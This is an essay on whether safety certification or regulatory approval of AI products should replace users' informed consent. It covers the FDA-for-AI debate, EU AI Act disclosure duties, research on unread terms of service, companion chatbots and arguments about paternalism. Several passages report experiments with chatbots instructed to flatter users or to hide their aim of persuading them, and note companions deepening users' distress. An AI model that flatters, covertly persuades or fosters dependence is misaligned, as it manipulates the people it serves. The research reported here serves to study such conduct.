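# When safety certification replaces individual consent for AI products

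## What consent, certification and approval each do

Safety certification is a finding, by a product's maker or an outside body, that the product meets stated requirements. Lifts, toys and pacemakers all go through some form of it, and governments are extending it to products that use artificial intelligence (AI). One alternative for risky products is disclosure, in which the seller tells users what the product is and what may go wrong, and leaves the decision to them. Another is informed consent, in which a competent person understands the risk and voluntarily accepts it. Approval is the strictest arrangement. A regulator requires tests, reviews the results, and decides whether anyone may sell the product.

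A 55-year-old man whose chest hurts at night might type his symptoms into a chatbot and ask whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot could err by reassuring him when he is having a heart attack, or by sending him to the emergency department when he has indigestion.

Under disclosure and consent, the company may offer the chatbot as it stands if it honestly tells users that a language model writes the answers, that the answers can be wrong, and perhaps how often they were wrong in tests. The man weighs this against the cost of a night in the emergency department and decides how far to rely on what he reads. Nobody has checked the product on his behalf. He has consented to the risk if he understood the warning and went ahead, but not if he clicked past it, even though the company disclosed the risk.

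Now suppose the company asks a cardiology society for its seal. The society tests the chatbot on several thousand past cases with known outcomes. It has already decided how many heart attacks a chatbot may miss, say one in two hundred, and how many false alarms it may raise. The chatbot passes, and the seal goes on the opening screen. The man has now learnt something he could never have found out alone. He can still choose a rival chatbot without a seal, because it is free, because it works in his language, or because he doesn't much trust cardiologists. He may also disagree with the society that missing one heart attack in two hundred is an acceptable risk.

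Where approval is required, the company cannot offer the chatbot for this use until a regulator has seen the test results and agreed. If the regulator refuses because the chatbot misses one heart attack in a hundred, its judgment of acceptable risk replaces the man's. He cannot choose to accept the higher risk, even if he has read the whole file, lives three hours from the nearest hospital and would otherwise get no advice at all.

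Approval, as *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes it, gives a regulator two powers. The regulator can require a firm to test before taking a further step, such as release, and can use the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new drugs and many medical devices may go on sale.) Many rules contain only one of these powers, and testing without a veto is common. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not make release conditional on them. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe also publish testing guidance that firms can follow without asking permission. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the two powers reinforce each other. Firms test in the way the regulator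 wants because they cannot sell otherwise, and they test more than they would if left to themselves because the regulator's bar is probably higher than theirs.

### When a certificate takes the place of consent

The cardiology society's seal gives the man information without restricting what he may do. He may well accept the society's judgement in place of his own, but he chose to do so and can stop. A certificate replaces consent only if the law bars uncertified products or if the user cannot in practice choose otherwise.

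A law can bar products from sale without requiring a regulator to grant permission for each one. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the maker of a system classed as high-risk must show before sale that it meets the legal requirements, and in many cases the maker does the assessment itself. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a control on entry to the market, distinct from approval proper. The difference matters a good deal for how far anyone should trust the result. It matters less for the man with chest pain, since in both cases a product without the right paperwork cannot lawfully be offered to him.

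Certification can also remove choice in practice, which is easier to miss. Suppose no law requires the seal, but the main phone app stores list only certified health chatbots, or the man's insurer pays only for certified ones. He is still legally free to use an uncertified chatbot, but that freedom is of little use to him. American medicine already works partly in this way. Patients who want their insurer to pay need a licensed provider and, as a rule, a product on the insurer's list of covered drugs, so insurance serves, in Carpenter and Ezell's phrase, as a "de facto regulator" of what people can get. How much choice remains in practice is a matter of degree and can't be judged from the law alone. Someone who can easily switch to a free rival has a real alternative, but a nurse whose hospital has bought a single certified system may have to change jobs to avoid using it.

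Approval leaves patients more choice than its critics sometimes suggest. In a video about the FDA's mandate, an agency official said that "the FDA is not your doctor" and gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. The agency grants a marketing authorisation, and a 66-year-old can then talk to a doctor and decide whether to take the vaccine. The regulator determines which products are available, and patients choose among them but cannot consent to one that has not been approved.

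A bar on unapproved products applies only to products that meet the legal definition. Carpenter and Ezell point to nutritional supplements, which people buy for their supposed health effects although no regulator has approved them as medicines. For software, whether a product meets the definition depends heavily on what the maker says it is for.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose AI

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker says it is for; US device law has the near-identical term "intended use". The EU AI Act defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The maker's own words therefore largely determine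 the purpose. A company that advertises "heart attack triage for adults" has declared a specific purpose, while one that advertises "a helpful assistant" has declared almost none, even though the same person may ask both products the same question.

General-purpose AI is a model, or a system built on one, that can perform a wide range of tasks its developer did not specify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however its developer brings it to market, and that other firms can build into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system as a product based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes.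 ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, and the GPT model it runs on is a general-purpose AI model.

General-purpose language models can do many jobs because of how they are trained. Wang and colleagues contrast them with older AI, which developers train on examples of one job, such as predicting who will repay a loan. A general-purpose model learns by filling in missing words, or predicting the next ones, across an enormous body of text. In doing so it forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for jobs nobody trained it to do. Another company can then adapt the finished model without knowing how the original developer built it, and the original developer need not know what that company will use it for.

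A certificate normally attaches to a purpose because a tester has to know what counts as a right answer. To test a tool that only sorts chest pain, evaluators can take records in which doctors later confirmed the diagnosis, keep them out of the training data, and count how often the tool agrees. Wang and colleagues explain that when the task is fixed, evaluators know what to measure, can limit the inputs they have to cover, and can repeat one another's tests. The purpose also determines how much error is tolerable. Missing one heart attack in two hundred might be acceptable for software that assists a doctor, but far too many for software that people consult instead of calling an ambulance. In a bedtime story, errors about the heart harm no one. Without a stated task, evaluators use sets of questions to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues judge the link between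 those scores and performance on any particular real job to be often quite tenuous.

### AI products today and the quarrel over an "FDA for AI"

Companies release most general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on the basis of disclosure. Users accept terms of use, which commonly say that the answers are no substitute for professional advice, and a line near the text box warns that answers may be wrong. A company that does not present its assistant as a medical product generally needs no medical regulator's permission to release it, no matter how many people ask it medical questions.

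A company that gives its software a medical purpose is more likely to have to meet rules before selling it. In the United States the software may count as a medical device, and the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. The EU has its own device rules, and the AI Act adds pre-market requirements, phased in over several years, for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and education. Regulators can also change how much checking the law requires for the same software. On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed important device requirements for clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that research would have to keep pace with deployment.

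Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, urged the US Senate in 2023 to adopt something like the FDA's system for AI, which could extend approval to general assistants. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus recalls asking for "preflight testing" of models that companies deploy at large scale, ideally mandatory and independent, and welcomes the support of Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind. Preflight testing would amount to approval only if someone could refuse a release based on the results, which the phrase does not specify.

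In May 2026 the White House seemed to be heading the same way. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would release future models once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead invites developers to give the government early access to certain advanced models. A clause that the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) singles out as critical disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had already ruled out licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs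 Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said on the day of signing that the order was meant only for models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities. He added that cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to a sympathetic account in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

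Sriram Krishnan gave the bluntest refusal a month later, telling the Financial Times on 3 July that "There will not be an FDA for AI", as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported. He objected to a central agency that would oblige developers to hire "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Headlines attributed this to the White House, but Krishnan had left the government in June, according to 凤凰网科技's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026). His remark was therefore a former adviser's forecast, and the official position is the clause in the June order. Weeks before the interview, the same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model and had held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials can evidently stop a release without an approval regime, which in Carpenter and Ezell's sense needs required tests as well as a veto.

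On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, proposed that AI companies should have to satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports his argument that a drug company must persuade the FDA and spend something like a billion dollars doing so, and that AI companies should face at least the same burden. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), the idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that he had recently attended, and he wants independent assessment in place of a company's word about its own product. He does not ask for AI development to stop. He considers regulation urgent because matters could be far worse within a year or two as AI helps to improve AI, though he offered this only as a guess.

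Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, asks what it would take to get approval. Hinton's comparison to the FDA makes clear that the company would carry the burden of proof, but not what it would have to prove. Unlike a drug company, which can name a molecule and a disease, the maker of a general assistant cannot name a task or a typical user.

Hinton's worries and the June order also cover a different kind of harm from the one facing the man with chest pain. A cyberattack or a system that escapes control would harm people who never used the product, and no user can consent on their behalf. The man with chest pain is mainly risking his own life, so a regulator who takes the chatbot away from him for his own good is acting paternalistically and has to explain why his informed consent would not have been enough.

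## What user consent and disclosure can and cannot do

For centuries, doctors thought it proper to hide most things from their patients. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the change from that practice to modern informed consent through the Nuremberg Code, which followed the medical atrocities of the Second World War, and the bioethics of the 1970s. Under the modern rule, a patient's consent is valid if the patient is competent to decide, has the relevant information, understands it, and agrees voluntarily. A chatbot user's consent to a risk must meet the same conditions to be valid in this full sense, and each condition also requires something of the company.

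Competence is the ability to make the decision at hand, and it varies with the decision and over time. An adult who can judge a chatbot's recipe may, during a manic episode, be unable to judge its advice about medication. A doctor can notice confusion or panic in person, but a chatbot company typically has only an email address and a self-reported date of birth. To check competence, it would have to find out more about its users, which many of them would resent.

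To meet the information condition, the company has to tell users what can go wrong, how often and how badly, when they use the product as they intend to. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true but of little help to the man with chest pain, who needs to know how often the chatbot misses a heart attack. The company can tell him only if it has tested for this. He then has to understand how the figure applies to him that night. Under medical ethics, the professional is expected to check that the patient understands. A chatbot company could check by asking the user two short questions before a medical conversation starts, but sign-up screens usually ask only for a click.

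Consent is voluntary if the person can refuse without losing something essential and nobody is manipulating the choice. A nurse whose hospital has bought a single certified system has little room to refuse. A company that tunes its product to keep people talking may be manipulating their choice by shaping their desire to keep using it.

European data protection law already sets a demanding standard for consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people may withdraw it at any time. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so a user can validly agree to let a company store his messages without agreeing to the risk of bad medical advice.

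### Who reads the terms

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 74 per cent accepted its privacy policy without opening it. The students could not skip the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but half spent 14 seconds or less on them. The terms let NameDrop pass data to the US National Security Agency and take each user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-three per cent of the students agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed these clauses.

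Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, found much the same behaviour when they ran a similar test on 500 Americans aged 50 and over, this time with a clause demanding a kidney or other "redundant organ". More than three-quarters agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83 per cent accepted the terms. People are no more diligent on real sites than in this survey, where participants may have assumed that no court would enforce the organ clause. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite tracking data on more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites, of whom fewer than 0.2 per cent opened the terms.

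McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an average American would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. The median policy among 75 popular websites was 2,514 words long, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and they estimated that an average American visited 1,462 different sites a year. The number of sites is the least certain input because they scaled it up from monthly figures, and their estimates of the total range from 181 to 304 hours. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, said in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) that she did not spend 244 hours a year reading them either.

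Someone who uses AI deals with far fewer companies. Suppose they have accounts with five. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected archived versions of AI companies' privacy policies up to August 2025. Their counts give the average length of each policy, and the dates of the first and last versions allow a rough estimate of how often the policies are revised.

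| Provider | Average length (words) | Minutes at 250 words a minute | New versions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 15.1 | 5.3 |
| xAI | 5,646 | 22.6 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistral | 2,462 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| All five | 18,298 | 73.2 | 5.0 (mean) |

Reading all five policies once takes 73 minutes at 250 words a minute. Rereading each policy whenever it changes, about five times a year, brings the total to 91,490 words, or about six hours. A slow reader at 175 words a minute needs nearly nine hours, and a fast one at 300 needs about five. If each company also has terms of service as long as NameDrop's (4,741 words), reading those once adds 95 minutes at 250 words a minute, for a yearly total of a little under eight hours.

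That is one working day, so lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the web of 2008. But Tao and colleagues found that the policies were about 54 per cent longer than those of ordinary software, highly vague, and written at college level. Because they are privacy policies, someone who spends eight hours reading them learns something about how five companies handle data but almost nothing about how often their chatbots miss a heart attack.

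### The case against mandated disclosure

Law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring sellers to inform buyers normally fail in this way. They later extended the article into a book, which Ben-Shahar (2014) summarizes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

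Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book draws its main examples from consumer credit, medical consent and privacy policies. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a largely admiring review, sets out the evidence. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents. Some studies find that disclosures improve people's understanding, but not nearly enough for a good decision. Many people do not want to make the decision themselves. In one study, half of patients preferred their doctor to choose the treatment. Each new notice also takes attention from the existing ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying disclosures does not solve the problem, because lawmakers mandate disclosure mostly for complicated choices. The annual percentage rate reduces a loan to one number, but a borrower cannot use it to judge whether a prepayment penalty is worth accepting.

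Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure by whether it produces a well-considered decision by a well-informed person. That is a harsh test for a warning label, and Bubb objects that disclosure can also work by nudging people who never study it. But it is the right test for informed consent, because a company that says its users knowingly accepted a risk is claiming that they had the understanding Ben-Shahar and Schneider found missing.

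### Article 50 and the evidence on AI labels

The EU has nonetheless built one part of its AI Act on disclosure alone. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists four sets of duties:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes the exception for cases where this is obvious.
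- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark on the output.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must say that AI was involved.

According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, the last duty does not cover text that an editor has approved and is lighter for satire and art. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The chatbot and deepfake duties had no grace period.

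Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require tests, limit error rates or give any authority a role before release. A chatbot that never recognized the symptoms of a heart attack would still comply with it if users knew they were talking to a machine. Article 50 mainly adds this disclosure to a general assistant's dealings with its users, though other parts of the Act do more for the systems they cover.

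Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label in the last week of July, days before the duty began. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim of persuading them. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label, in the EU's design, saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal.

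People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw the AI label moved 13.1. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. The group that saw the instructions received more specific information and moved only 6.3 points, half as far as the group without a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had proved persuasive before, and they warn that the effect of such notices may fade once people have seen many of them.

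*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less hopeful result for flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another added that this can damage relationships. Both made people trust the chatbot somewhat less, but neither reliably made them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to apologise.

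The paper's title slightly overstates the contrast. Trust and perceived objectivity fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. The estimated drops in people's sense of being right were 0.08 and 0.09, with margins of error reaching to about 0.2. The stronger banners may therefore have had a slight effect on judgement too, but a large effect is very unlikely.

The persuasion notice may have worked better than the flattery banner because it was more specific. It told people what this chatbot was about to do to them in this conversation. The banner said only what the chatbot "may" do, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that people readily believe such a warning about everyone but themselves. The two experiments also measured different things, and a view on public policy is probably easier to defend than one's good opinion of oneself. If specificity does matter, general disclaimers such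 as "AI can make mistakes" are unlikely to work well. In a small exploratory survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a few of the 52 participants even read the disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

The evidence on labelling finished content, as opposed to live conversation, is similarly mixed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI model, named a human expert or was missing. Labels can still make people believe the content less, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) points out that they also cast doubt on accurate AI text and may make unlabelled falsehoods more credible. People also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI when disclosure is voluntary. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by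 Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed it lost trust, whether or not a rule required them to disclose.

### What disclosure does well

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary users and long or vague notices, but defenders of disclosure can propose short, specific ones. Bubb argues for testing by experiment which disclosures work, and thinks simple scores may be useful in some settings even if they leave a lot out. A health chatbot could show one figure on its opening screen, the share of heart attacks it missed in a standard test. The man with chest pain would understand that. Someone would first have to choose the test and run it honestly, so the best kind of disclosure depends on a certifier's work but leaves the decision with the user.

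Users don't all have to read the terms themselves. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, compares consent with tax returns, which millions of Canadians manage every year because they can get help. Intermediaries could read terms on people's behalf in the same way. One careful reader at a consumer organisation could find a clause about first-born children and warn everybody else. Researchers already do some of this work. OpenAI has published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of use involves suicidal thoughts or intent, but few users will see that figure. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) applied it to some 800 million users and estimated more than a million such conversations a week.

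Relying on intermediaries means trusting them, and that trust has been misplaced before. In the early years of online shopping, companies such as TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met basic privacy standards. McDonald and Cranor cite a study that found sites with the TRUSTe seal typically had less protective privacy policies than sites without it.

Disclosure can also change what companies do, even if customers never read it. When the United States made food companies print trans fat content on their labels in 2006, many changed their recipes. Published statements also give regulators something to enforce. American websites once posted privacy policies voluntarily, and McDonald and Cranor describe how the Federal Trade Commission then used its powers against deceptive practices to hold the sites to those policies. In the persuasion experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions favoured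 heavier penalties for the campaign behind it, which gives campaigns some reason to write instructions they would be willing to publish.

Companies can also respond by saying less. Tao and colleagues found AI providers replacing references to particular regulations with broader phrases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see the same danger in the statements of purpose they propose, because a company could write one dishonestly, so they want the statements to be binding and open to audit. Most of these gains from disclosure depend on someone other than the user checking, comparing or enforcing. They are good reasons to require disclosure, but they don't make a user's click informed consent.

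### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is designed for a lasting social relationship with its user. It has a stable personality, remembers personal details and often expresses affection. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and people increasingly use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Consent to this kind of use has the usual weaknesses of consent and several that are specific to AI.

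The provider may not know the risks. Language models develop human-like behaviour from their training text even where nobody designed it, and Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, doubt that developers can fully control it. They describe "emergent vulnerabilities", weaknesses that form in a particular user over months of conversation and that nobody could have specified at the start. A provider cannot warn new users about weaknesses they do not yet have. At most, it could report how often such weaknesses have formed in other users, if it has tracked them.

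The product also changes after the user has agreed to it. A company can replace the model behind an app overnight without changing the terms. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem for people whose data is used in training, who agree once while the uses of their data keep multiplying. Product changes can upset users of AI companions. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analyses Reddit posts, including one from a person who had long depended on an AI system and was distressed when the platform altered it.

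Dependence is the hardest case for consent because it weakens the user's will to withdraw. Fraser and colleagues report that many users begin with a practical purpose and only gradually come to treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. Someone who signed up for help with cover letters has not agreed to a relationship that is painful to leave. Zhu and colleagues found that dependence was the most common theme in 2,428 posts from two forums, with relapse and recovery close behind. One of the forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so the posts can't show how common dependence is, but they do show people trying to stop and failing. Telling users that the companion is a machine would not help much, because most already know. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot can deepen someone's distress over weeks or months even when the person knows what it is.

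Teo and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions ease loneliness and may in some cases have helped to prevent suicide. They also report that most documented interactions are harmless. An adult who understands the product and wants its company has a serious claim to use it without interference.

Children are different, since a 13-year-old cannot give valid consent to this kind of risk, however good the warning. Lawmakers acted after several deaths, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had a long romantic exchange with a chatbot on Character.AI. Fraser and colleagues caution that such cases do not prove that companions generally cause extreme outcomes. But between August and November 2025, New York, California and Australia brought in enforceable rules for products that had previously faced little beyond the transparency duties of Article 50.

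New York's law requires operators of AI companions to remind users, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, follows New York's law closely and adds duties towards minors, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. Australia's code relies more on age gates and content moderation, which Fraser and colleagues call "locks and blocks", and backs them with strong accountability duties. Another New York bill, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, would bar companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

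The reminders are a kind of disclosure that had no measurable effect in the two chatbot experiments, although neither experiment tested a notice that repeats every three hours or tested one on children. The crisis procedure, by contrast, protects a user who has read nothing and is in no state to make decisions, without taking the product away from anyone else. Fraser and colleagues would go further and place a general duty of care on providers. Hartzog (2024), in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, also wants duties, design rules and safer default settings, because he thinks transparency and consent will not be enough for AI.

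Rules for minors raise the problem of competence again. California's extra duties apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that never asks users' ages may owe a child less than a company that does. OpenAI has announced that it will predict users' ages, but it will sometimes mistake adults for children and children for adults. Stricter proof of age would mean collecting identity documents from people who use the product to talk about their loneliness.

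## When experts may decide in the user's place

A user who clicks past a chatbot's warnings has not given informed consent, but that alone does not entitle anyone else to decide for him. People marry, borrow and change jobs without understanding the risks, and few would accept an agency's veto. Replacing consent with certification therefore requires a further argument. Supporters of regulation cite harm to other people, users' ignorance, the failure of markets in which buyers cannot judge safety, and the idea that an authority can serve people better than their own judgement does.

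### Harm to other people

The least controversial argument has nothing to do with the user's own good:

1. A person's consent covers only the risks to that person.
2. The product also endangers people who have not agreed to the risk.
3. A state may restrict a choice to prevent serious harm to others, provided that no milder measure would do.
4. So the state may restrict the product, whatever its users have accepted.

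Even determined opponents of medical paternalism accept some limits on individual choice that protect other people. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan (2012) defends a right to buy medicines without a prescription, but she allows limits on antibiotics if free use would breed resistant infections. The bioethicist Alison Bateman-House, replying on the debate site Cato Unbound to Flanigan's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), gives the decongestant Sudafed as another example. American authorities moved it behind the pharmacy counter because some customers were turning it into methamphetamine, and allergy sufferers accept the inconvenience for the sake of others.

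The second premise is easy to apply too broadly. Craig Klugman, another contributor to the debate, counts the harm an addict does to family and colleagues. On that reading, almost any risky habit harms others, and a state could restrict drinking or mountaineering for the same reason. The third premise limits such restrictions. Bateman-House cites the public health principle of "the least restrictive alternative", under which authorities confine a tuberculosis patient to hospital only after milder measures have failed.

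This argument covers many AI products, because the buyer is often not the person at risk. A hospital chooses the software that reads a scan, and an employer chooses the software that ranks job applications. Neither can consent on behalf of the patient or the applicant. A rule about what hospitals may buy protects patients from the hospital's choice, so it is not paternalistic towards them. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act defined roles for providers, users, distributors and official bodies, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

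### Choices made in ignorance

Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, adapts an example from John Stuart Mill. Clive, out walking, starts across a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A certification board lists the bridge as dangerous on its website, which Clive has never visited. Most people would let a bystander who knows about the danger hold him back for long enough to tell him. The reasoning is as follows:

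1. Restraining a competent adult for his own good is wrong because it overrides his will.
2. Someone who does not know about a danger has not chosen to run it. Clive wants to reach the other side and has no wish to fall.
3. So restraining him until he knows does not override his will.

Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only with uninformed or impaired choices, from hard paternalism, which also overrides informed and competent ones. Once someone has understood a warning about a bridge, only hard paternalism could justify keeping them off it. A product ban still binds users after they have understood the risks. Soft paternalism therefore justifies warnings, waiting periods and competence checks more easily than it justifies bans.

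Respect for users' choices can support banning a product that almost no informed person would want. Suppose one health chatbot misses one heart attack in five, while free and equally convenient rivals miss one in two hundred. Banning the worse chatbot removes an option that almost no informed user would choose. But if it is the only one that works in the user's language, informed people will disagree about whether to use it, and a regulator that bans it imposes some people's preferences on the rest. Evidence that users skip the terms does not settle whether a ban is justified, because it does not show what they would have chosen after reading them.

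### The market for lemons

The economic argument does not depend on anyone being careless. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof considered used cars whose sellers know which ones are bad (the "lemons") while buyers do not. Applied to safety, the argument runs:

1. Sellers know how safe their products are, and buyers cannot tell.
2. Buyers will therefore pay only for the level of safety they expect on average.
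3. That price may not cover the cost of a safer product, so careful sellers cut corners or leave, and average safety falls.
4. So a rule that keeps unsafe products off the market can leave both buyers and careful sellers better off.

Suppose, for example, that a properly tested health chatbot costs its maker £12 per user and an untested one costs £2. Users who could tell them apart would pay £16 for the tested chatbot and £4 for the untested one. If half the chatbots on sale are tested, a user who cannot tell will pay at most £10. Makers who test cannot cover their costs, so they leave the market. Users then know that the remaining chatbots are untested and pay no more than £4. Makers who test could survive if at least two thirds of the chatbots were tested, because the average value would then reach £12. But any of them could still save £10 per user by dropping the tests without customers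 noticing.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) shows when a minimum standard improves a market in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A standard is most likely to help if buyers care a great deal about quality, extra quality is cheap to provide, and people place little value on the low-quality version. Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high, which keeps competitors out.

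The argument is weak where it moves from the first three premises to a ban. Buyers in the example lack information, and a reliable seal would supply it. The tested chatbot could then sell for up to £16 and the untested one for up to £4, and people who wanted the cheaper one could still buy it. A ban does better than a seal only if the seal fails. That could happen because sellers can get the seal without deserving it, as they did with privacy seals in the early days of online shopping, or because the person at risk is not the buyer.

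Chatbots fit the first premise well, even though many are free and price matters less than it does for cars. Users can abandon a chatbot only for faults they notice. They quickly notice if it is slow or cold, but they may never learn how often it misses heart attacks. Developers therefore have more reason to compete on speed and warmth than on medical accuracy.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the argument's three conditions:

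1. People will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they do not.
2. On the matter in hand, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on those same reasons.

If all three conditions hold, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of the matter rather than adding one more piece of advice to it.

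A man with chest pain who asks a chatbot whether he needs emergency care wants to survive, but he also wants to avoid a night in the emergency department with indigestion. A regulator that has tested forty chatbots against confirmed diagnoses can probably serve those aims better by limiting his options than he can by picking from an app store. Few people would consider choosing a triage tool an important part of running their own lives. But the regulator must act to serve his aims, so a ban that officials imposed to shield domestic firms would lack authority even if it kept him safe.

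On this view, the man need not have agreed to the regulator's role, because an authority's legitimacy depends on whether it does its job. Kirby explains that for Raz, consent cannot normally make an authority legitimate, although it can tip the balance in marginal cases.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepted that a government's authority can vary from person to person, and that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to it on the safety of drugs. A general ban binds the pharmacologist too, so Raz's argument can't fully justify it. The state needs another reason to bind people who know more than the regulator, such as the difficulty of making exceptions.

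Raz adds that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people need a reliable way to find out whether a body meets the conditions. Kirby finds passages in Raz's work both for and against also requiring people to believe that it does. Even if people only need a way to find out, this requirement counts against a certifier that keeps its tests and record secret, however good its decisions are.

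*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects that Raz's main test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If that is right, good results are not enough for legitimacy, and people who live under a safety standard may have a claim to a say in it even if experts alone would have set a better one.

### Flanigan's case for certifying without prohibiting

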